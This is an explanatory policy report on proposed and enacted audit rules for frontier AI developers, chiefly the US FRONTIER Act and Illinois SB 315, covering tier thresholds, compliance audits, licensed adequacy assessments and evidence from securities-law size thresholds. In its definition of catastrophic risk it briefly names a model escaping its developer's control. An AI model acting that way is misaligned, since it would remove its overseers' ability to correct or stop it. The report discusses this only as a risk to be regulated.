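# Tiered audit rules for frontier AI developers: annual compliance audits and licensed independent assessment

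## What is a tiered audit regime for frontier AI, and where do the proposals stand?

A tiered audit regime for frontier AI is a set of rules under which outsiders check the companies that build the most capable AI models, with heavier checks for larger companies. US laws and bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The fullest design so far is a bill in the US House of Representatives, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and Congress has not passed it.

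The July text would sort developers into three tiers. Every company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Companies in the middle tier, "large frontier developers", would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, an outside check of whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. The top tier, "very large frontier developers", covers companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, for an adequacy assessment, in which the IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards reduce risk enough, regardless of what the developer promised.

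The case for tiers is mostly about sparing smaller developers compliance work. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin argued that only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and that smaller ones should spend their time on new technology instead of federal paperwork.

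Both checks start from a developer's frontier AI framework, its written procedures for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes, in specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Those ways include helping with a biological weapon and escaping the developer's control. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a framework would have to cover the developer's risk thresholds, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, the response to incidents, and decisions about release and internal use. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements by rule.

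AI companies had written safety frameworks before any US law required them. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares those commitments with eight other laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine provide for a written safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication in some form. A statute can add a legal duty to follow the framework. The wording published by the New York State Senate requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company that fails to follow its framework then breaks the law, but someone still has to discover the failure.

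### Three questions an outsider can ask

Suppose a company's framework promises that, before releasing a new model, staff will test whether it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and that the company will not release a model that scores above a stated level until extra safeguards are ready.

A compliance audit checks whether the company kept the promise. The examiner checks whether staff ran the test, whether they ran it on the version that customers received, and whether anyone released the model despite a high score. An examiner can answer most of these questions from records, and much of the work doesn't require deep knowledge of biology.

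In an adequacy assessment, the examiner judges whether the developer's promise was good enough. The test may be too easy for its result to be meaningful, the stated level may be too high, or the safeguards may be easy to get around. The examiner therefore needs expertise in the danger itself and some standard for what counts as enough.

An assessor could test whether a model is safe by trying to get help with weapons from it, without reviewing the company's paperwork. This provides evidence about one model at one time, but little evidence about how the company will handle its next model.

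A company that promised a weak test and ran it on schedule has complied even if its model is dangerous, while a company that skipped a demanding test it had promised has not complied even if its model is harmless. A clean compliance audit is therefore useful evidence that a company keeps its commitments, but it doesn't show whether those commitments were worth much.

The FRONTIER Act separates the second and third questions less sharply than this example does. The benchmark for the IVO is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could hardly apply that benchmark to a framework without also judging the models it covers. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce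 within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. But the main duties in the July text do not include a government certificate of safety before each release. Federal testing before release depends on agreements with developers. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as having such agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department.

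People in the debate often confuse these questions. CSIS, for example, uses the heading of third-party evaluations for both outside tests of models and outside audits of companies. This matters because a legislator who votes for "audits" may have any of the three in mind. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

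### From licensed regulators to the FRONTIER Act

The idea of licensed private assessors predates all of these bills. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed it in *Regulatory Markets*. They argued that legislatures and agencies lack the specialist knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their scheme the government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to pursue them, and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. They hoped competition among the regulators would produce better methods. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a more modest role, since it would assess a framework that the developer wrote, but it would also need a licence, and developers would also have to buy its services.

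The compliance audit originated separately, in state legislation. California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut a model down and to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill. Industry fought it hard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and proposed third-party evaluation of models as one way to make the field more transparent.

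The next two laws nevertheless passed without mandatory outside checks, as CSIS recounts. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, had no such requirement at first. In July 2025 legislators added a duty for developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but they removed it before Newsom signed the bill that September. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with a similar duty, but the bill met fierce opposition and no longer had it when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. On outside evaluation, both laws require only that developers disclose whether they used an evaluator. A pending Massachusetts bill does the same, and the EU's AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations either.

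Illinois broke the pattern with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which makes the outside audit compulsory. A Michigan bill would do the same but is not close to passage. CSIS concludes from the state record that the heaviest proposals failed while moderate ones that mirror industry practice became law. That is a fair account of SB 1047's failure, but the Illinois law suggests that an audit requirement did not make a bill too heavy to pass, or at least no longer does. This history shows what legislators could pass at the time, but it is not evidence about whether audits work.

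In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the release after a White House executive order on AI security and after the Illinois legislature passed its bill, but before the governor signed that bill. The sponsors presented the draft as a text for comment and said it "isn't a final product" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

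The June draft gave both jobs to one kind of examiner. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would license IVOs, and each large frontier developer would retain one to verify compliance with its framework and ensure that the framework was adequate. The trade news outlet Broadband Breakfast, in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), reported a revenue threshold of $500 million a year and audits every six months. It also reported that the auditing rules and the draft's ban on state rules about how companies build AI models would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

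Seven weeks later, the sponsors had separated the compliance audit from the adequacy assessment. The July bill requires a yearly compliance audit of every large developer but reserves the IVO's adequacy assessment for the very large ones, so fewer companies would face the more demanding assessment. Other parts of the bill became stricter. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill, notes that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. It also notes that the bill adds a public registry of developers and a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether the assessors remain independent of the industry.

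Groups that favour regulation gave the bill a qualified welcome. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for mandatory audits, called it the strongest federal proposal to date but asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. AVERI also made a request about timing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), made the same complaint more sharply in an ARI statement. He said the bill would block state laws on catastrophic risk immediately, while the private market in assessors meant to replace them "will take years to set up". The July text sets a 180-day deadline for the rules on licensing IVOs, but firms would then have to apply, obtain licences and hire people. Carson's objection seems right as far as the text goes, and delaying preemption until licensed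 bodies exist would meet most of it. He also objected that the July preemption, unlike June's, has no end date.

### The White House accord

While the bill was pending, President Donald Trump signed an accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, including safety assessments by both internal and external auditors. Trump has spoken of "self-policing".

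AP does not report what standard the external auditors would apply, so it is unclear which of the three questions they would answer. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could also drop its auditor after an unwelcome finding. The accord's importance for the legislation is probably political, since six companies that audit rules would affect, either directly or through their customers, have now endorsed outside auditing in principle. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley, had already observed that third-party auditing has support from both large developers and safety advocates.

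### The bill in December 2026

H.R. 9925 has not moved since its introduction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred on 23 July to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and, for the parts within its remit, to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026) reports that Trahan urged Energy and Commerce to take it up when members returned from the August recess. On 17 September, Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the June package could form a single bill for a floor vote in December. A news search found no report of a hearing.

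Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, in a House where Obernolte's party no longer sets the agenda. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

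On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a revised bill. A search did not turn up the outline itself, so this summary relies on press accounts, which agree on one large change. The July bill would forbid states to place "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning what they disclose about catastrophic risk, how outsiders audit or verify them, and how they report incidents. Under the outline, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes it, the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, which lawyers call floor preemption. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report of two further changes. One is a broader duty to report safety incidents, and the other is a set of new disclosure and auditing rules for companies that use AI systems to build their successors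 with few people involved, known as recursive self-improvement.

| | June discussion draft | July bill (H.R. 9925) | November revision, from press accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers subject to outside checks | One, above $500 million in yearly revenue | Two, by revenue and AI spending | No change mentioned |
| Compliance audit | By a licensed IVO, every six months | By an independent auditor, every year | Adds audits for recursive self-improvement |
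| Adequacy assessment | By an IVO, for all large developers | By an IVO, for very large developers only | No change mentioned |
| Licensing authority | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No change mentioned |
| Cumulative duties | One audited tier, so nothing to add up | Each higher tier carries the lower tiers' duties | No change mentioned |
| State law | Three-year preemption | Preemption in named areas, with no end date | Preemption of weaker state laws only |

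The blanks in the last column are only weak evidence that the audit structure will survive, because reporters wrote about the fight over state law and could easily have missed a change in licensing. Trahan had not released the full text as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trahan's office had said the July preemption clause was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. A federal floor would instead let Illinois keep its compulsory audit if it counted as more protective than the federal rule, and other states could go further. Someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. That would be difficult if a state law required compliance audits of more companies and the federal law required adequacy assessments of fewer, because the two aren't directly comparable.

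The bill may no longer be bipartisan after the change. Obernolte had not signed on to it by the time of the Politico report, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She has reasons to, since Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and is drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill that would set a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Yet 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would still have to sign the bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which counted 11 co-sponsors for the FRONTIER Act in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

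Forecasts for federal legislation differ. At the panel on 1 December, neither Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center nor Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Nat Purser of AVERI was more hopeful, telling AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because state laws are putting pressure on federal lawmakers. That pressure is likely to grow, as Fiefia plans to bring back a Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports. Keith reports that Utah legislators are weighing whether to make audits mandatory and how to handle the conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

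## Which developers fall into which tier?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's tier depends on the computing power used to train its models, its revenue, and its spending on AI development. The bill applies only to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The July text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office would count operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (two ways of adjusting a trained model) as well as from the original training run. It is less clear whether a company that makes small changes to somebody else's model would have to count the operations used to train the original.

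To reach the upper tiers, a company must also meet two financial conditions. A large frontier developer has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A very large one has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Both figures include affiliates' revenue and spending. Because $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year, the spending condition almost alone determines which companies reach the middle tier. Spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, whether a company books it as a running cost or as an asset. Developers would have to recalculate these figures on the first day of every month. After the bill's first year, a company that newly qualified as large would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

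Illinois's SB 315 uses a single threshold, under which a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. California and New York use the same figure (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Because Illinois has no spending condition, its law can cover a company that the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave in the bottom tier. A retailer with $10 billion in yearly sales that spends $300 million in total on a single frontier model would need an annual audit in Illinois from 2028, but the FRONTIER Act would require only the bottom tier's reports on models and incidents. The federal bill could also reclassify a growing company sooner. A start-up whose sales take off in February stays below the Illinois threshold until the following January, but it could move up a federal tier in any month.

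### Four invented companies

Suppose that each of these companies has trained a frontier model, has no affiliates, and earns and spends at a steady rate.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $60 million | $0.9 billion | Bottom tier | Below the line |
| Birch | $3 billion | $12 billion | Large | Above the line |
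| Cedar | None | $12 billion | Bottom tier | Below the line |
| Elm | $20 billion | $40 billion | Very large | Above the line |

Alder passes the federal revenue condition but misses the spending condition by $100 million, so no outsider has to check it under either law. Elm exceeds every threshold, so it would need a compliance audit in Illinois, and under the federal bill an adequacy assessment as well.

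Birch spends enough to qualify for the top federal tier but doesn't earn enough. It would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit, but no licensed body would judge whether the framework was any good. In Illinois, where its $1 billion a year is twice the threshold, it would be in much the same position as Elm.

Cedar spends the same amount as Birch but falls into neither upper tier because it sells nothing. It would not have to publish a framework or undergo any audit. If it kept its model in-house, it would not have to publish a report on the model either, since that duty arises only when a developer makes a model available to others. It would then have to report serious safety incidents and little else. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the model in an emergency, but there would be no outside assessor to warn of one.

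### Which real companies qualify

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the top tier at "roughly five companies" but doesn't list them. The five most likely companies are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This is an inference from public figures, which are good for revenue but poor for AI spending. Developers also rarely publish how much computing power they used, so the 10^26 test is hard for outsiders to check.

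Google and Meta clearly meet both conditions. In their 2024 annual reports, Meta reported revenue of about $165 billion and research and development costs of about $44 billion, and Google's parent, Alphabet, reported about $350 billion and $49 billion. Only part of that research was on AI, but $10 billion over three years is a small share of it. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion and research and development costs of $6.7 billion in the first half of that year. Two such half-years would meet both conditions. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, a pace that passes $5 billion in under five months. It doesn't publish comparable figures for its development spending, but it could hardly have stayed at the frontier for three years on much less than $10 billion.

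xAI is the company for which affiliates matter most. SpaceX, for which Elon Musk forecast about $15.5 billion in revenue in 2025, bought it in February 2026. Here the July text has an oddity. It defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", and read literally that leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly. This is probably a drafting slip, and one that the sponsors could fix in a few words.

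Microsoft and Amazon would meet the financial threshold and qualify if they have trained their own models above the computing threshold. It is difficult to determine what counts as AI development at these companies because both run data centres that train models and also serve customers. The bill would count only amounts "attributable to" development, but it doesn't specify how to divide the amounts for a shared data centre. The division hardly matters for a company far above $10 billion, but it could decide the tier of a company near that threshold.

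Developers in the middle tier are harder to name. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies above the June draft's single threshold of $500 million a year, and both have since outgrown the July bill's middle tier. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, is more like Cedar. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* cites a value of $32 billion for SSI and calls the gap in the June draft the "Ilya loophole". The July bill would put such a lab in the bottom tier as soon as it began training a frontier model, and would keep it there, however much it spent, while its revenue was below $50 million.

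### Why sort companies instead of models?

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's system as risk-based, but its tiers use size as a proxy for risk and don't depend on what a model can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) defend that choice most fully in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that much of the danger lies in how a company behaves, and that rules about the properties of individual models would miss it. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. An insider might sabotage the systems the company relies on for safety. Or a company might let a very capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology work with a weak model that has that knowledge, even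 though each model is tolerable alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it. US law regulates medicines largely product by product, which works because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, since a failure inside a bank can make a sound product risky overnight. A practical argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that the set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do, so legislators can keep track of it, and a high spending threshold exempts start-ups.

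This argument seems right about what an examiner should look at. It is less persuasive about whom to examine, since a large budget makes a dangerous model more likely but isn't necessary for one. The FRONTIER Act also only partly follows the argument. A developer's framework has to cover each of its *frontier* models, so a very large developer could leave out a smaller model even if that model turned out to be dangerous. The bill also wouldn't cover a company that stayed below 10^26 operations, however much it earned and spent.

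Ball and Ramakrishnan offer, only as an illustration, a trigger based on spending instead of computing power or revenue. It would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Among the invented companies, it would cover Birch, Cedar and Elm but not Alder, which is probably the result most people would want.

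### Objections to the lines

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls requiring developers to pass both thresholds a loophole. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything, as Cedar does. He wants Congress to put a developer in the top tier if it passes either one.

A company that has found $12 billion for development can afford an assessment even without income from customers, so inability to pay is a weak defense of the revenue condition. A lab without customers does expose fewer people to its models, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model escaping its developer's control, which can happen without customers. The sponsors evidently agree that this matters, because the IVO's assessment would cover a developer's internal use of its models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*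 credits the July text's new spending test with catching labs that have modest revenue and enormous spending at the heavier tiers. The test does catch Birch in the middle tier, but it doesn't catch such labs in the top tier, and Cedar falls into neither tier.

King is right about the gap, but making either condition sufficient goes too far, because the retailer with $10 billion in yearly sales and one $300 million model would then count as a very large frontier developer. Dropping the revenue condition would bring Cedar into that tier without adding the retailer.

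He also objects to the limits on who may change the thresholds and in which direction. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise any of them by regulation, but could not lower them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* proposes allowing the computing threshold to be lowered, and King would let it move in either direction. One reply is that a power to lower thresholds is a power to regulate more companies, and that Congress should keep it. Small developers would also gain some certainty, since no official could lower a threshold to cover them.

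That reply works better for the money thresholds than for computing power. Inflation and rising budgets will push more companies over fixed dollar amounts, so the main risk there is that the tiers will cover too many companies, which an official could correct. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so dangerous models can fall below a fixed computing threshold. The bill would instruct the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds, but an official who concluded that the computing threshold was too high could only tell Congress.

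Training compute may also stop indicating how dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering, rather than building the much larger model many people had expected. o1 performed better when it had more time to think, which no measure of training compute captures. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many small models working in parallel might also be more dangerous than one large model.

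They also show that it can be unclear which operations to count. Developers restart failed training runs from an earlier checkpoint, and someone has to decide whether the wasted operations count. Developers also train models on text generated by other models, which took computing power to produce. If a capable model discovers a more efficient design, its successor may need less computing power to train and fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts reinforcement learning but leaves most of the other questions open, so a company just under the threshold would have a strong incentive to choose the answers that keep it there.

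Supporters of compute thresholds have only ever claimed that they are a rough proxy. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expected the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold set in 2025. That would make missed models a smaller problem for the leading companies and over-coverage a larger one. For now, the 10^26 threshold probably covers the companies that matter most. The greater risk is that it misses a smaller developer that gets a similar result with less compute.

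King suggests keeping the compute line but also covering any model that scores high enough on one of several demanding tests chosen by the Department of Commerce. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that triggers of this kind give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring regulation. Having the government run the tests would reduce that problem, but someone would first have to notice that a small developer's model was worth testing. A spending line avoids this because it doesn't depend on test results, and it would work best as a second way to qualify alongside the compute line.

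### What size thresholds did in securities law

No developer has yet undergone an audit under these rules, so the best evidence on size thresholds comes from financial auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires larger US-listed companies to get an auditor's report on their internal controls. Regulators postponed this requirement for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. For most of the period researchers have studied, the exemption applied to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million.

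Peter Iliev used that line as a natural experiment in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Companies just above and just below $75 million are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the rule. Some companies had shrunk their float to stay below the line, which would bias a simple comparison, so Iliev sorted companies by their float in 2002, before they had much reason to manage it. He found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees for small companies. It also made reported earnings more conservative, as legislators had hoped, but on balance it reduced the companies' market value. These findings cover only small companies in the rule's first years, when auditors and clients were still learning how to apply it.

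In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman examined whether companies that were still exempt now had a reason to stay small. They compared these companies' behaviour with that of companies the exemption didn't cover. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, and cut the number of shares held by outsiders. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can hold down a share price. Each of these differences could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that explains them all.

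*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, 2024) uses this avoidance to estimate what the rules cost companies. It studies several float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. More companies were just below the thresholds than would be expected if companies ignored them, and the paper uses that excess to work out how costly the rules must be to make staying below worthwhile. The estimate for the median listed company is 4.1% of its market value. This covers a whole set of disclosure and governance rules, so the internal-controls report accounts for only part of it. The paper also finds that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed US companies.

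The cost findings apply poorly to the top tier. Audits have a large fixed cost, which is why they weigh so heavily on a company worth $75 million. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside check of a frontier developer costs $20 million a year. Over 36 months that comes to $60 million, which is 0.6% of the minimum AI spending for a very large developer. For a company that has only just entered the middle tier it is 6%, so the case for sparing smaller developers has some force there. But the savings from an exemption have to be weighed against the risk it leaves unchecked. When a small listed company has poor controls, its own investors bear most of the loss, whereas a dangerous model could do just as much harm if a small lab built it.

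The findings on avoidance carry over better, though not to today's largest developers. OpenAI won't give up most of its revenue to get below $5 billion, and the tier has only about five companies, too few to detect bunching statistically. Avoidance is more of a concern among companies approaching a threshold. They would have easier options than shrinking, such as classifying a shared data centre as a customer service, or stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations. A lab in Cedar's position could put off selling anything. The incentive might also be stronger than in securities law, because an adequacy assessment can lead to demands for new safeguards that cost far more than the assessor's fee. If Congress keeps the three-tier design, it would be sensible to let the Under Secretary check how companies near a threshold have counted their spending and computing power. The July text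 contains no specific power to do that.

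## What does the annual compliance audit check, and what can it miss?

The compliance audit in the July text of the FRONTIER Act checks whether a large frontier developer followed its own published framework. The audit's rules are in section 4(c) of the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

A developer would have to hire an auditor within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later, and again every year after that. The developer's framework is due by the same date as the first hiring. An auditor hired that day would have no past conduct under the framework to examine, so the first useful report would probably arrive well into the following year. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit and no period the report must cover. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could probably set both by regulation.

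The auditor does not need a licence. It must use generally accepted auditing methods and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had taken on a few such specialists as contractors would probably qualify. The developer picks the auditor and judges whether it qualifies, and no official approves the choice beforehand.

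The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the results. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer or earning a bonus for a clean report. They might not stop it from selling the developer advice on the same framework it audits, since the bill doesn't define "financial interest," which often means a stake or a loan. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client.

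The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. Access to systems is especially valuable because an auditor who can search the logs doesn't have to trust a summary prepared for the audit. The developer may, however, impose security protocols, including limits on taking notes, a ban on copying or removing documents, and review only on its own premises. Some of these records could help an attacker, so there are good reasons for such limits. But an auditor who can't keep copies will struggle to show later what evidence supported a conclusion.

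The bill handles this better for the licensed bodies that would conduct adequacy assessments. The security limits on those bodies must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and their reports must describe any material limit on access. Section 4(c) has neither safeguard, and adding both would be an easy fix.

The auditor's report would have to contain seven things:

- a description of whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework
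- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, the procedures and assigned responsibilities by which a company makes sure that it follows its own rules
- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
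- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful of these because it is relevant to the next release as well as the last one. A developer may have run every test it promised only because one employee remembered to. An auditor who examines the controls could find that nobody had the authority to stop a release, even if no release needed to be stopped that year.

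The bill doesn't define "substantially" or "material" in this context. It also doesn't set a level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the examiner's conclusion should give. Accountants distinguish two levels. For reasonable assurance, the examiner tests enough evidence to make a serious undetected error unlikely. For limited assurance, the examiner mostly asks questions and reports that nothing wrong came to light. The bill's reference to generally accepted methods might come to require reasonable assurance, but a developer could argue for limited assurance, which costs less.

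Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It would send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove trade secrets, details of its cybersecurity and "risk-prevention mechanisms", and anything that would endanger public safety or national security or break another law. Risk-prevention mechanisms are much of what the audit examines, so the developer could redact much of the report, although it must describe and justify what it removes.

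A separate clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. It is not clear how the two provisions fit together, but the Under Secretary probably gets the whole report, while the Attorney General, who would bring the enforcement cases, gets only the redacted one.

The penalty for violating section 4 is up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Section 4 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so a deviation that the auditor reports may itself be a violation. But the bill sets no penalty for a bad report alone, and section 4 does not require the developer to act on the auditor's recommendations.

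Section 4 doesn't specifically forbid lying to the auditor, because its ban on false statements covers only the reports that developers publish about their models. A developer that withheld records would break the access rule, but one that misled the auditor about them might not violate anything in the section. The auditor would then depend on staff to speak up, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Members of the public could confidentially report a serious safety incident, but a skipped test usually wouldn't count as one.

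### How Illinois's audit differs

Much of the audit clause in Illinois's SB 315 is word for word the same, but its scope is different. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Law firms describe the scope more loosely. Levi and colleagues write of an audit of developers' compliance, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Neither description makes clear whether the auditor checks compliance with the framework, the Act, or both.

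The Illinois audit checks whether a large developer has met its duties under Section 10 of the Act. The developer must follow its own framework, which has to cover ten listed subjects, and review it every year. It must also publish a report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover duties elsewhere in the Act, such as incident reporting and the protection of whistleblowers.

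If a company's framework doesn't describe how it protects its model weights, a federal auditor could still find that the company fully complied with the framework, but an Illinois auditor would have to report the omission. Neither auditor would have to judge whether the protection was strong enough.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The framework | Section 10, which includes following the framework |
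| First audit duty | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
| Auditor's access | Materials, records, staff and systems | "All materials reasonably necessary" |
| Misleading the auditor | No specific ban in section 4 | The ban on false statements about compliance probably applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
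| Enforcement | US Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | Illinois Attorney General only |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both give 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit duty. That date is correct for companies that already qualify, but the 90-day rule applies to companies that cross the threshold later.

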